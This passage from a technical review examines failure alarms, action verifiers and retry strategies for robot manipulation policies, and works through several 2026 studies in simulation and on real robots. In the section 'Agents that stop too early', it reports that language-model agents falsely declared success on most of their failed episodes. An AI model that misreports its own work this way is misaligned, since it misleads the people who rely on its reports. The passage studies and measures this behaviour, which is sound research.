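Sentinel's STAC and two of FIPER's threshold types use conformal calibration, which limits false alarms without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. For a constant threshold, it works as follows:

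1. Collect M successful runs and record the highest score in each.
2. Choose the false-alarm rate δ that you can tolerate.
3. Sort the recorded scores from lowest to highest and use the one at position (M + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up, as the threshold.

If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ordering. The probability that its score exceeds the threshold at any point during the run is therefore at most δ.

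With 50 runs and δ = 5%, the threshold is the 49th score. With 10 runs, the threshold would be the 11th score, which doesn't exist. A 5% guarantee needs at least 19 successful runs. Sentinel's chair-pushing test used only 10 runs, so the best possible guarantee was 1 in 11, or about 9%.

Combining monitors changes the guaranteed limit on false alarms. In a union, where either monitor can raise the alarm, the limits add up. A designer who wants to keep a union of two monitors at 5% could therefore calibrate each at 2.5%, which takes at least 39 successful runs. Under agreement, where both monitors must fire, Römer and colleagues prove that the limit for a single monitor still holds, because the combined alarm can't fire more often than either monitor alone. This doesn't require the monitors to be independent, but multiplying two 5% limits to get 0.25% does. In Sentinel, STAC has a guarantee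 but the VLM doesn't, so their union has none.

The guarantee also doesn't cover missed failures, since the calibration uses only successes. It no longer holds when conditions change, which is when a robot most needs an alarm. Römer and colleagues calibrated at target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10% and averaged the results. Their tests included blocks of new sizes and targets in new places. On these tests, the novelty monitor alone, with a constant threshold, raised false alarms on 55% of successes. Requiring the monitors to agree still gave false alarms on 13% to 16% of successes with the two threshold types that have a guarantee. FIPER's main reported results use the per-step threshold, which has no guarantee.

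### RESCUE: is the alarm worth acting on?

Even a 90% detection rate doesn't show whether stopping the robot helps. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation, where they could rewind a run and try something else.

The researchers ran two policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated household tasks from the LIBERO benchmark and a harder version of it, LIBERO-Plus. Every 8 or 10 steps, they saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy. They then ran each saved state forward at least four times, with small random disturbances to the arm's movements. In some of these branches the policy continued as before, and in others the robot first performed a fixed recovery routine. The study covers 1,562 original runs, 262 of which failed, and 128,340 branches.

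A saved state counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the success rate from that state was at least 50%. Of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failed runs on LIBERO-Plus, only 14 contained a recoverable state if the policy just continued, compared with 34 if the robot could also use the routine. In those 14 runs, the last recoverable state typically came at step 44 of 220. Every monitor tested fired after the last recoverable state in more than half of the cases where the comparison was possible. These late alarms don't necessarily mean the monitors were poor, since an alarm at a random time would also have been late in about 73% of recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures.

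#### The cost formula

RESCUE's main calculation assumes that an alarm stops the run, and that someone resets the scene and the robot starts again. A failed run needs a reset anyway, so a correct alarm saves only the time the robot would have spent failing. A false alarm adds a reset and a new attempt that nobody needed. Acting on alarms pays off only if the false-alarm rate on successful runs is below

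f* = p / (1 − p) × d × c × (T − t) / (1 − c × r + C)

The first factor is the number of failures per success, where p is the share of runs that fail. The rest of the top line is the average saving per failure:

- d is the share of failures that the monitor detects
- c is the cost of one step, measured in resets
- T is the step at which a failed run would have ended
- t is the average step at which the alarm fires on a failure.

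One false alarm adds the time for one reset plus C, the average time to complete the task from a fresh start, minus the r steps that the interrupted run still needed.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assume that a typical successful run costs a tenth as much as a reset. For OpenVLA-OFT, 13.7% of runs failed, all by reaching the 220-step limit. A perfect detector that recognised every failure at step 0 would save 0.23 resets per failure. A false alarm would cost about 1.24 resets. There are 0.159 failures for every success, so

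f* = 0.159 × 0.23 / 1.24 = 2.9%

The limit for this perfect detector is between 2.8% and 3.3%, depending on when the false alarms occur. For π0.5, which failed less often, the limit is between 2.0% and 2.4%.

Real monitors can tolerate far less, because they miss failures and raise alarms late. One simple monitor measures the time since the gripper last moved more than a centimetre. The researchers set its threshold to give a 5% false alarm rate on validation runs.

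| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 88% | 52% |
| Average alarm step on failures | 133 | 129 |
| Affordable false-alarm rate | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

With OpenVLA-OFT, acting on this monitor's alarms raised the cost per completed task by 28%, from 0.297 to 0.381 resets. None of the monitors reduced the cost for either policy on LIBERO-Plus. When the researchers instead chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response never raised an alarm on the test runs.

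The real monitors scored better on standard measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but on the cost measure they did not beat never intervening in any of 15. One reason for the difference is that every failure in the study ran to the time limit, so a score that only counted elapsed time could separate failures from successes perfectly by the end, when it was too late to save any time.

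#### How far the result extends

The 2% to 3% limit on false alarms depends on how much a successful run is assumed to count relative to a reset. If it counted half as much, the limit with OpenVLA-OFT would be about 11% for a detector that caught every failure and about 4% for the gripper monitor, still below the monitor's actual rate of 7.25%. Alarms are also more useful when failures are common. In a test where the researchers weakened the policy until 34% of runs failed, a monitor modelled on SAFE produced a small saving, equivalent to 0.04 resets per task.

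The study also leaves out damage, since a failed run in the simulator only wastes time. If a failure could break the robot or injure someone, preventing it would be worth far more than 0.23 resets, and a much higher false-alarm rate could be acceptable. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that they did not calibrate their costs on real robots.

### How one oversensitive monitor spoils a union

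RESCUE tested monitors one at a time, but its limits also apply to a union. Adding a better monitor can help a union catch more failures and catch them earlier, but it can't remove any of the union's existing false alarms.

If a designer combined the gripper monitor with a perfect one, the union would detect every failure immediately. With OpenVLA-OFT, it would help only if its false alarm rate stayed below about 3%, but the gripper monitor alone has a rate of 7.25%. Under RESCUE's assumptions, the robot would do better with no alarms than with the union, and best with only the perfect monitor.

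Other members can raise many more false alarms than that. The SAFE-style monitor had a target of 5% false alarms but reached 26.5% on tasks held out from its training. Acting on its alarms added about 0.50 resets per task and almost tripled the cost of each completed task. Sentinel could have had a similar problem. In the object-covering task, GPT-4o raised false alarms on 95% of successful runs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all of them. Sentinel used Claude 3.5 Sonnet there instead, but choosing a model this way requires labelled runs from the task. Even with the chosen models, Sentinel's false alarm rate of 10% to 14% is several times RESCUE's limit, although the tasks and failure rates were different.

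Requiring two monitors to agree could reduce false alarms enough to make acting on them worthwhile. Two independent monitors as good as the gripper monitor would both fire on only 0.5% of successes and on 77% of failures. If the joint alarm also came at step 133, acting on it would help as long as it fired on fewer than about 0.9% of successes, so this pair would be good enough. But the joint alarm has to wait for the slower monitor. If it came at step 170, the limit would fall to about 0.5%, and the benefit would disappear. Even a mild correlation between the monitors (φ = 0.2 on successes) would raise the joint false alarm rate to 1.9%, which is above both limits. Nobody seems to have tested such a pair with RESCUE's method.

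### Confirming one alarm over time

A designer with only one monitor can require it to fire several times in a row. Song, Qian and colleagues (2026) did this in *VLA-Corrector* with a small neural network that estimates the risk of failure from two camera views, the robot's joint readings and its recent actions. They trained it in simulation on labels from a rule with access to the exact positions of objects.

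On recorded data, the network detected 94.9% of risky moments, but only 61.1% of its warnings were correct. That share is low partly because risky moments were rare. The reported figures imply that the network flagged only about 7% of safe moments.

During a run, a gate triggers an intervention only when the estimated risk reaches 0.40 at four consecutive checks, and it then waits for ten checks before it can trigger again. With the gate, precision rose to 79.2%. Some of this gain may come from the higher threshold rather than the four confirmations, because the threshold on recorded data was only 0.033. Precision also doesn't measure how many failures the stricter gate missed.

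Each check by the monitor uses the last eight samples, seven of which are shared with the next check. Requiring four consecutive checks to agree removes brief flickers, but all four can make the same mistake if the arm blocks the camera throughout, so they are not equivalent to four separate monitors.

When the gate triggers, the system adds a recovery instruction to the policy's prompt. The robot recovered in 75.0% of these cases, compared with 77.0% when the rule with access to exact positions triggered the instruction. In simulated tests with noisy actions and displaced objects and goals, overall success rose from 70.9% without help to 80.2% with the network and 82.6% with the rule. On a real robot, success rose from 82.5% to 88.3% over 120 trials per method, a difference that could be due to chance.

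A gate with 79% precision can still be useful here because, after a false alarm, the robot keeps working under a modified instruction and nobody has to reset the scene. In simulated runs without disturbances, where there was little to correct, the success rate was 94.1% with the network and 93.7% without it, so unnecessary interventions did no visible harm.

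## Tests of choosing an action from several checked candidates

A failure alarm responds to what the robot is already doing, but a verifier can also compare several possible actions and choose one before the robot moves. It then only has to identify the best candidate, not determine whether that candidate is good enough.

Liu, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *RoboVerify*, tested choosing among several candidate actions on robots that had just failed. A VLA policy, π0.5, does the routine work. When it drops a block, for example, a language-model agent takes over and tries to finish the interrupted step. In each round, the agent examines the scene and commands a short movement. Frontier models do this fairly well but are expensive, and cheaper models fail far more often. RoboVerify has a cheaper model propose five actions in each round and then choose one.

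### One round of RoboVerify

1. The model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, makes the same decision five times in parallel, starting from the same conversation and camera images. Each attempt measures the scene with software tools, such as one that converts a pixel into a 3D point. It ends with a target position for the gripper and a command for its jaws. No attempt receives the others' results.
2. A program pools all the 3D points that the five attempts measured and records which attempt produced each one.
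3. The program computes a table of geometry. For each candidate, the table lists where the gripper would go, how far it would move, what the jaws would do and when, and the three pooled points nearest to the target. It contains only quantities, not verdicts.
4. The same model, in a fresh conversation, acts as the verifier. It receives the images, the proposals, the measurements and the table, but not the reasoning that led to the proposals. It names the interrupted step and checks whether each candidate acts on the right object, matches the measured positions, times the gripper correctly, avoids collisions and drops, and makes progress. It then picks one candidate, which it cannot edit.
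5. The robot carries out that action, and the next round continues from the conversation that produced it. The other four conversations go no further.

Each proposal does come with a short explanation, but the verifier's instructions describe these explanations as unverified claims.

Suppose four attempts place a drawer handle about 40 cm from the robot's base, and the fifth picks the wrong pixel and places it at 46 cm. An agent that samples only once has nothing to compare its reading with. Pooling the data reveals the disagreement, because one reading is 6 cm away from the other four. The verifier still has to work out which reading is wrong, since the majority does not automatically win. The table can make this harder. It lists the three points nearest to each candidate's own target, so the fifth candidate's bad reading appears as a close match. If that attempt took three readings around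 the wrong spot, they could fill all three places.

In one logged round, the robot had failed to grasp a tile shaped like a 5. The first candidate aimed 2.0 cm from the nearest measured point and would have closed the gripper before re-centring it, probably missing again. The verifier chose a candidate that aimed 0.6 cm from a measured point and closed the gripper only after aligning it. In a block-stacking round, it rejected a plan to lay one block across two others because the measured distance between them contradicted the plan. Distance was not its only criterion in that round, since it also passed over the candidate that aimed closest to a measured point because that candidate would have lowered the block off-centre.

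In 25.2% of 3,863 rounds, the verifier chose an action substantially different from the first candidate's. Its stated reasons for rejecting the first candidate included the risk of a collision, drop or rule violation in 60% of those rounds, lack of progress in 25%, and misperception, meaning a mismatch with the measured scene, in only 13%. These stated reasons may not be what determined the verifier's choices.

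### Why the choice has to beat chance

Suppose each candidate is good with probability p, independently of the others. At least one of K candidates is then good with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. If the verifier picks a good candidate with probability σ whenever there is one, then

probability of a good action = σ × [1 − (1 − p)ᴷ]

With p = 0.6 and five candidates, the part in brackets is 1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.99.

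| How the robot chooses | σ | Probability of a good action |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a single sample | – | 60% |
| Picks one of five at random | 0.61 | 60% |
| Uses a fairly good verifier | 0.90 | 89% |
| Uses a perfect verifier | 1 | 99% |
| Uses a verifier that favours bad candidates | 0.50 | 49% |

Picking one of the five candidates at random is no better than sampling once, because each has the same 60% chance of being good. Extra samples help only if the verifier picks better than chance.

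Choosing with a real verifier doesn't always beat choosing at random. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated kitchen robot whose policy outputs each action together with a predicted image of the result. They saved the simulator's state at 48 decisions, tried 16 sampled actions from each, and let the policy finish the task after each one. A random choice would have succeeded 68.9% of the time and a perfect choice 79.2%. Choosing by the policy's own estimate of success gave 66.7%, as did choosing by a VLM's judgment of progress. Choosing the predicted image most similar to the current one gave 68.8%.

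At 42 of the 48 decisions, all 16 actions succeeded or all 16 failed, so the choice made no difference. At the other six, two of the scores never picked a successful action and the third picked one once, about as often as a random choice would. Six decisions are too few to show that the scores are worse than chance. But in a second test with 64 decisions, the actions picked by the best score succeeded only 51.6% of the time, compared with 50.2% for random choice and 59.4% for perfect choice. Selecting candidates whose movements differed more didn't help either, since a perfect choice among them succeeded no more often.

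### 520 failures and a real robot

To test RoboVerify, Liu and colleagues collected 520 failures of π0.5 on 35 simulated tasks, a benchmark they call TakeOver-520. The agent takes over right after the failure, or just before it if the robot couldn't undo the failure. Nobody tells the agent which step the policy was attempting.

The experiment compared RoboVerify with the same cheap model and with a frontier model, GPT-6 Astra, each sampled once per round. The table shows the share of failures each agent recovered from and its average cost per episode.

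| Simulator | Cheap model, one sample | RoboVerify | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo | 25.0% ($0.19) | 50.5% ($1.09) | 55.0% ($11.18) |
| RoboCasa | 9.4% ($0.25) | 33.3% ($1.69) | 38.3% ($13.76) |
| PolaRiS | 25.8% ($0.14) | 56.7% ($0.87) | 64.2% ($6.45) |
| All 520 episodes | 19.8% | 46.0% | 51.4% |

RoboVerify closed 83% of the gap between the two models at about a tenth to a seventh of the frontier model's cost. The simulators used rules to determine success, and the audits described earlier found defects in such rules. But the same rules applied to all three agents, so the defects matter less for the comparison than for the absolute success rates.

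RoboVerify recovered 166 episodes that the single-sample agent didn't, but failed on 30 of the 103 episodes that the single-sample agent recovered. Some of these differences are probably due to luck, since both agents sample their actions at random.

The real-robot test used two arms and three tasks: placing a roof block on two cubes, folding a T-shirt, and putting a named object into a basket. The agent performed the whole task instead of rescuing a policy. In 24 trials per method, the single-sample agent succeeded 5 times (20.8%), RoboVerify 18 times (75.0%), and the frontier model GPT-6 Astra 19 times (79.2%). RoboVerify's improvement over the single-sample agent is too large to be chance, but 24 trials are too few to show that it matches GPT-6 Astra, because the true difference could be 20 percentage points or more in either direction.

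### Separating the samples, the choice and the evidence

Liu and colleagues removed parts of RoboVerify on 120 of the RoboDojo episodes:

| Version | Recovered |
|---|---|
| One sample | 17.5% |
| Five samples, random choice | 20.0% |
| Five samples, verifier without the geometry table | 32.5% |
| Full RoboVerify | 44.2% |

As the formula predicts, sampling several candidates without a good way to choose among them added almost nothing (three episodes). Letting the model choose without the geometry table added 12.5 points, and the table added another 11.7. If we treat the versions as separate samples, the gain from the table falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. All versions started from the same states, so a paired comparison might give a clearer answer.

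The experiment removed the pooled points and the table together, so it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from comparing measurements between candidates and how much from checking each candidate's numbers. It also doesn't test the effect of hiding the candidates' reasoning. Nobody tested the parts separately on the real robot. The verifier there was instructed to trust the images when they conflicted with the numbers, so the real-robot result provides little evidence about the table's value.

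A further experiment measured how much sampling more candidates reduces error when the choice among them is nearly perfect. In 30 simulated episodes, a program that knew the true positions of all objects calculated the correct next movement and selected the candidate whose target was closest to it. The average error was 8.0 cm with one candidate, 5.5 cm with five (about a third less), and 4.7 cm with sixteen. Some improvement is inevitable because the closest of several scattered guesses tends to be closer than a single guess, and these averages don't show how often a candidate was good enough to succeed.

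The five candidates differed substantially in 44.2% of the 3,863 logged rounds, for example by aiming more than 3 cm apart or giving different gripper commands. In 12.8% of rounds, they differed in the basic task, such as which object to move.

### From one round to twenty

A small improvement per round matters because a recovery takes many rounds and one bad action can ruin it. If each round goes well with probability q, independently of the others, then n rounds all go well with probability qⁿ. Liu and colleagues estimated that 5.7% of rounds fail with a single sample and 1.7% with RoboVerify. Over twenty rounds, this gives

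one sample: 0.943²⁰ = 31%

RoboVerify: 0.983²⁰ = 71%

Cutting the failure rate per round by four percentage points more than doubles the chance of completing the recovery.

The two failure rates are estimated from whole episodes rather than by counting bad rounds. The estimates use only the 163 episodes that GPT-6 Astra had recovered, and n is the number of rounds Astra needed. An agent is therefore known to be able to fix these failures, which is why 71% is so much higher than RoboVerify's 46.0% on the full benchmark.

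The formula fits RoboVerify's results well. For the single-sample agent, it predicts 58% success on the shortest third of these episodes and 19% on the longest third, but the observed rates were 50% and 24%. So success fell more slowly with length than a constant failure rate implies. This could happen if some episodes are hard from the start and others easy, whatever their length.

### Errors that all five candidates share

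These estimates also suggest that the candidates are not independent. If one sample fails 5.7% of the time, five independent samples would all fail less than once in a million rounds. Nearly all of RoboVerify's remaining 1.7% failure rate would then have to come from bad choices by the verifier. It seems more plausible that in some rounds all five candidates are wrong for the same reason.

For example, suppose the scene makes every sample bad in 10% of rounds, and each sample is good with probability two thirds in the other 90%. A single sample is good 60% of the time, as in the earlier example. But the chance that at least one of five is good falls from 99% to 90%, and extra samples cannot raise it above 90%. Correlated errors among judges limit the accuracy of a vote in much the same way.

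RoboVerify's candidates share a model, cameras, measuring tools and a conversation. Pooling can expose an error that one candidate makes, but not one that comes from what they share:

- **Misleading depth.** *When Depth Lies* (2026) explains that a depth camera can report the surface behind a transparent object instead of the object itself. All five candidates would then agree on the wrong distance. The effect can be severe: in *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (2026), a real robot couldn't grasp a transparent storage box at all using raw depth readings, but succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts after a neural network had corrected them.
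- **A constant offset.** *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) describes a robot whose vision system had a depth error of 2.5 cm. Averaging five measurements reduces random noise but leaves such an offset unchanged. In that case, a language model identified the error after failed attempts and added a correction.
- **The wrong object.** *PhysCaP* (2026) reports that a vague description can lead a robot to measure the wrong one of several similar objects, and that repeating the measurement doesn't fix this. If all five candidates measure the same wrong bottle, their positions will agree.

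Simulated depth cameras usually return exact distances, so TakeOver-520 probably contains few errors of the first two kinds and may make pooling look more reliable than it would be on real hardware.

The shared conversation can also preserve mistakes. All five candidates start from the chosen attempt's earlier reasoning. The verifier's note about the goal passes to the next round too, and the verifier keeps that goal unless the evidence clearly contradicts it. This keeps the robot's plan consistent, but a mistaken goal could persist. *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026) describes a related failure in which a robot's agent recognised that a measurement was wrong and then measured again from the same faulty position.

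The verifier is also the same model that generated the candidates. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues from tasks outside robotics that this can still work, because the verifier can focus on points where several attempts disagree, and a targeted measurement can supply evidence that the original attempts lacked. But errors the model tends to miss can remain if nobody checks the relevant claims. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images and found that they accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. This happened even in a fresh conversation where the model wasn't told who wrote the answer, so RoboVerify's similar precautions may not be enough.

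The published failure cases don't show how often any of this happens. In the simulated examples, the single-sample agent runs out of time while RoboVerify succeeds, and in all three verifier decisions described in detail, the verifier rejected a questionable first candidate. Liu and colleagues don't analyse the 281 episodes that RoboVerify failed to recover. They could use the program that knows the true object positions to count the bad rounds where none of the five candidates was good and those where the verifier overlooked a good one. More samples or a better verifier would help with the second kind, but a shared error would need a different camera, sensor or model.

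### Other ways to judge the candidates

In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a small neural network called HDH as the verifier. For each task, they recorded the policy's own attempts and trained HDH to predict from recent observations and actions whether an attempt would succeed. The policy then proposes two actions, and the robot carries out the one with the higher predicted chance of success.

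In simulation, the policy succeeded 78.8% of the time on its own, 77.5% with a random choice between two actions, and 82.3% with HDH. These differences are small, but on a real arm HDH raised the number of successes from 67 to 101 of 150 trials, which is unlikely to be chance. Checking with HDH added about 5% to the time per decision in simulation. With GPT-6 Astra as the verifier, a decision took about ten times as long as with the policy alone, and success was no higher than with HDH.

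HDH depends on the labels of past attempts rather than on one model checking its own proposals. If some failures were labeled as successes, the network can learn to prefer actions that lead to such failures. It also needs separate training for each task.

*Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026) checks whole plans instead of short movements. A VLM proposes three plans, and a second model samples three predictions of how the scene would change under each. A learned critic discards plans whose predicted steps don't fit together, then ranks the rest by a weighted sum of consistency and how well the predicted result meets the goal. Both scores come from the same predictions, so a convincing but wrong prediction can raise both.

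On a real arm, Verify2Act succeeded in 50 of 60 trials, compared with 32 for the VLM alone. Better plans explain little of the improvement, because the VLM's plans were already correct in 56 trials. Most of it came from fewer slips while grasping and placing, even though both versions used the same movement skills. The critic may have favoured plans that were easier to carry out, but the experiment doesn't test this.

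The critic's approval was also less informative when the predictions it relied on were worse. When Eze and Crick used a different prediction model, 59% of approved plans succeeded, compared with 67% of plans that the robot carried out without approval. In a simulated assembly task with the original model, 61.8% of approved plans succeeded.

*Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026) introduced VERITAS, which needs no training for the verifier. At the start of a task, a VLM uses one camera image to draw the path the gripper should follow. The policy then proposes five short movements at a time, and the robot carries out the one that stays closest to the path. Scoring takes less than a millisecond because the VLM doesn't have to run again. The success rate rose by an average of 12.6 percentage points in simulation and 35 on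 real robots, and the simulated gains levelled off beyond eight candidates.

Zhang and Shah note that the method can only choose among movements that the policy proposes, and that a fixed path may fail if the scene changes quickly. Every candidate is also scored against the same path, so an error in the path affects all the scores. If the VLM draws the path to the wrong drawer, the best-scoring candidate is the one that heads most directly for that drawer, and sampling more candidates only helps the robot reach it.

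## Retry and recovery experiments with wrong feedback

After a robot acts, the result must be checked before the robot can stop or try again. If a failure is marked as a success, the robot stops too early. Marking a success as a failure causes extra work, but a later check may still correct the error.

### A false "done" and a false "not done"

Suppose the drawer robot pushes the middle drawer, and each push closes it with probability 50%. After each push, a verifier returns "done" or "not done". The robot stops on "done" and pushes again on "not done", up to five pushes in total. Pushing a closed drawer has no effect.

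A false "done" leaves the drawer open for good, because the robot makes no further checks. A false "not done" costs one more push, after which the verifier gets another chance. If each push works with probability s, the chance that the drawer ends up closed after at most n pushes is

s × (1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹), where q = (1 − s) × (1 − FP)

Here FP is the false-positive rate, and q is the chance that a push fails and the verifier detects the failure. The false-negative rate doesn't appear in the formula.

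| Verifier | Drawer ends closed | Average pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 97% | 1.9 |
| Accepts 20% of open drawers | 82% | 1.6 |
| Rejects 20% of closed drawers | 97% | 2.2 |

The verifier with false positives even looks more efficient because the robot stops sooner. But the comparison assumes that an unnecessary retry is harmless. If the robot were stacking blocks, another attempt could knock over a finished stack.

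### A success detector with errors added on purpose

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of error in simulation. In the paper's system, a VLM planner looks at the scene and issues a short command. A VLA policy carries it out until a success detector signals that the command is complete, and the planner then issues the next one. The detector is a VLM that also receives exact information from the simulator, such as which objects are touching.

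Without added errors, the robot succeeded on 57.4% of long tasks with the detector, compared with 52.4% when the planner took over every eight seconds. On short tasks, the two methods did about equally well.

Hu and colleagues then corrupted the detector's verdicts at random with probability 10%, 30% or 50%, adding false positives in one set of tests and false negatives in another. At 10%, performance rose slightly. At the higher rates, false positives reduced success drastically, while false negatives had a moderate effect.

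Their explanation is that a false positive makes the planner move on, so it might tell the robot to put a banana in a bowl when the gripper never picked the banana up. After a false negative, the policy keeps working on the same command, and the next check can correctly end that command.

That second part depends on how Hu and colleagues added the errors, which were independent from one check to the next. Even a detector that rejects half of all finished commands therefore needs only two checks on average to accept one. A real detector that misses the banana because the arm blocks it will probably miss it again at the next check. Hu and colleagues warn that such a detector could keep a command running for a very long time. In a separate test, they found that long gaps between planner decisions made tasks with several steps run out of time. The moderate harm they measured from false negatives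 is therefore probably an underestimate.

False positives can be worse when they are independent than when they are correlated, because each check on an unfinished command is another chance to stop too early. If the detector checks five times before the command is complete, an independent 10% error rate per check gives a 41% chance of stopping early, and a 30% rate gives 83%. If all five checks always erred together, these chances would stay at 10% and 30%. However, a persistent false positive can also recur each time the robot retries the command, so it isn't necessarily less harmful than independent ones.

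### Checking twice

Whether errors persist also determines how much a second check helps. Suppose the drawer robot now stops only if two checks in a row return "done", and each check alone accepts 20% of open drawers.

| How the checks err | Open drawers accepted | Drawer ends closed |
|---|---|---|
| One check only | 20% | 82% |
| Two checks, independent errors | 4% | 94% |
| Two checks, partly shared errors | 11% | 88% |
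| Two checks, identical errors | 20% | 82% |

In the third row, the arm blocks the camera after 10% of failed pushes, and both checks then accept. After the other 90%, each check errs independently with probability 11%. With m checks, the share of open drawers accepted is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11ᵐ

Adding more checks cannot bring this below 10%, but moving the arm out of the way before the second check or reading the joint sensor could.

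Requiring two acceptances also causes more false negatives, but for the drawer these cost only pushes, so it is a good trade.

### Agents that stop too early

Language-model agents that control robots through software tools often declare their own failed attempts successful. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested two such agents on 30 simulated tasks and scored the outcomes separately, without telling the agents the scores. Claude Code declared success at the end of 82% of its failed episodes, and Codex did so in 71% of its own.

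The agents often had evidence that they had failed. Bai and colleagues gave a fresh judge only the final images the agent had already received, and it identified 70% of Claude Code's false claims of success and 81% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same model in a new conversation. These figures cover only false claims, so they don't show how many real successes the judge would have rejected. In most cases, the agent had declared success without looking again.

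*FEIJOA* (2026) reports a similar result from trials with Spot, a four-legged robot. The test used 20 placing and wiping actions that had failed, and varied what the agent received before choosing its next step:

| Information given to the agent | Failed steps treated as done |
|---|---|
| Status text | 9 of 20 |
| Status text and images from before and after | 6 of 20 |
| The same, plus a separate verifier's verdict | 2 of 20 |

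The last row makes the verifier look better than it is. The researchers found the 20 failures by manually checking the attempts it had marked as failures, so the sample left out any failures the verifier missed.

Correctly detecting a failure helps only if the robot can recover from it. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks after each grasp and placement, which agreed with human-verified labels 89% of the time. Reporting failed actions to the agent left task success at 73.3%. When the system also retried those actions automatically, success was 66.7%, though with 60 episodes per version this drop could be due to chance. Only 2 of the 32 corrections recovered a failed grasp.

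### A verifier that hurts a working robot

Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, gives a simple formula for when retries help, as the successes they recover minus the ones they spoil. For a robot that retries whenever its verifier rejects an attempt, this becomes

change in success = (share of failures) × (1 − FP) × r − (share of successes) × FN × h

where FN is the false-negative rate, r is the chance that a retry fixes a failure, and h is the chance that it spoils a success. For the drawer, h is zero. For the grasp corrections by Bai and colleagues, r was about 6%.

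Sethi's own experiments used text tasks. In one set, a verifier separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, but using it took more than four times as many model calls and changed none of the final outcomes. Detecting an error doesn't improve the outcome if the system never replaces the wrong answer or replaces it with another wrong one.

The formula also shows that the same verifier can help a robot that usually fails and harm one that usually succeeds. If the verifier rejects 60% of failures and 30% of successes, and r and h are both 30%, retries raise the success rate by 12.6 percentage points for a robot that succeeds 20% of the time, but lower it by 3.6 points for one that succeeds 80% of the time.

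*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern on a real robot arm. The robot used a language model to plan the steps of a task and a separate policy to carry them out. A VLM checked the plan and each completed step. If it reported a failure, its reasoning went back to the planner, and the robot tried again up to three times.

They compared an ordinary VLM, InternVL3-8B, with two versions of the same model trained on more than 36,000 examples of robot planning and execution. One of these, Guardian, also wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In half of the trials, a person disturbed the robot by moving an object or swapping it for a wrong one. Added up over the three tasks, the results were:

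| Verifier | Success in normal trials | Success in disturbed trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Untrained VLM | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Trained, without written reasoning | 41 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

In normal trials, the robot succeeded six fewer times with the untrained VLM than with no verifier. The drop could be chance, although success fell in all three tasks. Pacaud and colleagues attribute it to the VLM's poor ability to tell success from failure. In disturbed trials, where the robot nearly always failed without a verifier, the same VLM almost tripled the number of successes.

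The untrained VLM also helped a little in simulation, raising average success over ten tasks from 45% to 49%, while Guardian raised it to 54%. A designer who tested the untrained VLM only in simulation, or only under disturbance, would have concluded that it was safe to add.

Guardian did much worse on *FailBench*. The real-robot tasks were new to Guardian, but Pacaud and colleagues ran them in their own laboratory. A designer with a different robot should measure the verifier's effect on that robot, including in runs where nothing goes wrong.

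### Retrying with the wrong diagnosis

A verifier may also explain why an attempt failed, and the explanation can be wrong even if the verdict is right. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, measured how much this matters when a language model writes programs for a simulated robot arm. Their method works as follows:

1. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, writes a Python program to lift a cube or stack one cube on another. It receives the objects' exact positions and no images.
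2. If the program fails, a set of rules assigns one of 14 labels to the failure, such as a grasp that did not secure the object.
3. A lookup table turns the label into fixed advice. For a failed grasp, the advice is to grasp the object at its centre.
4. The simulator resets the scene. The model writes a new program with the advice in its prompt but without the old program.

The model had up to five retries, and a geometric test of the final scene decided whether each one succeeded. Aphale and Singh started every method from the same 252 failures and varied the advice:

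| Advice given for the retries | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| None (resampling) | 68.3% |
| Matched to the failure | 85.3% |
| Meant for a different failure on the same task | 86.1% |
| One fixed text for each task | 86.1% |

Advice for the wrong failure worked about as well as advice for the right one. All 627 pieces of substituted advice had a different label from the failure they followed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 6.3 points in favour of the mismatched advice to 4.8 points in favour of the matched advice, so a small effect is possible.

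If every retry had the same chance of success, recovering 68.3% of failures in five retries by resampling would require a chance of about 20% per retry. That is close to the 18.9% of first programs that succeeded, so resampling was probably just drawing more programs of the same quality. Recovering 85.3% with advice would require about 32% per retry, which suggests that the advice made each program better.

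On 700 new scenes, Aphale and Singh gave the model the fixed advice before any failure, and success on the first attempt rose from 19.3% to 36.9%. They also changed the wording of the instruction, so the advice may not account for all of the increase.

#### When the wrong advice does harm

Suppose the robot lifts a cube and drops it, but the feedback is that it never tried to grasp the cube and should grasp before lifting. Although the diagnosis is false, the advice is correct for any lifting task, so the model can follow it and still write a program that holds on to the cube.

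In a nut-insertion task, the robot has to hold the nut by its rim, but the advice for a failed grasp was to aim for the centre. The model recovered from 97.5% of 40 failures without advice and 82.5% with it. The failure label may well have been accurate, since a grasp can fail on a nut as well as on a cube, but the advice came from tasks with differently shaped objects. With feedback from other failed nut insertions, recovery was even lower, at 62.5%.

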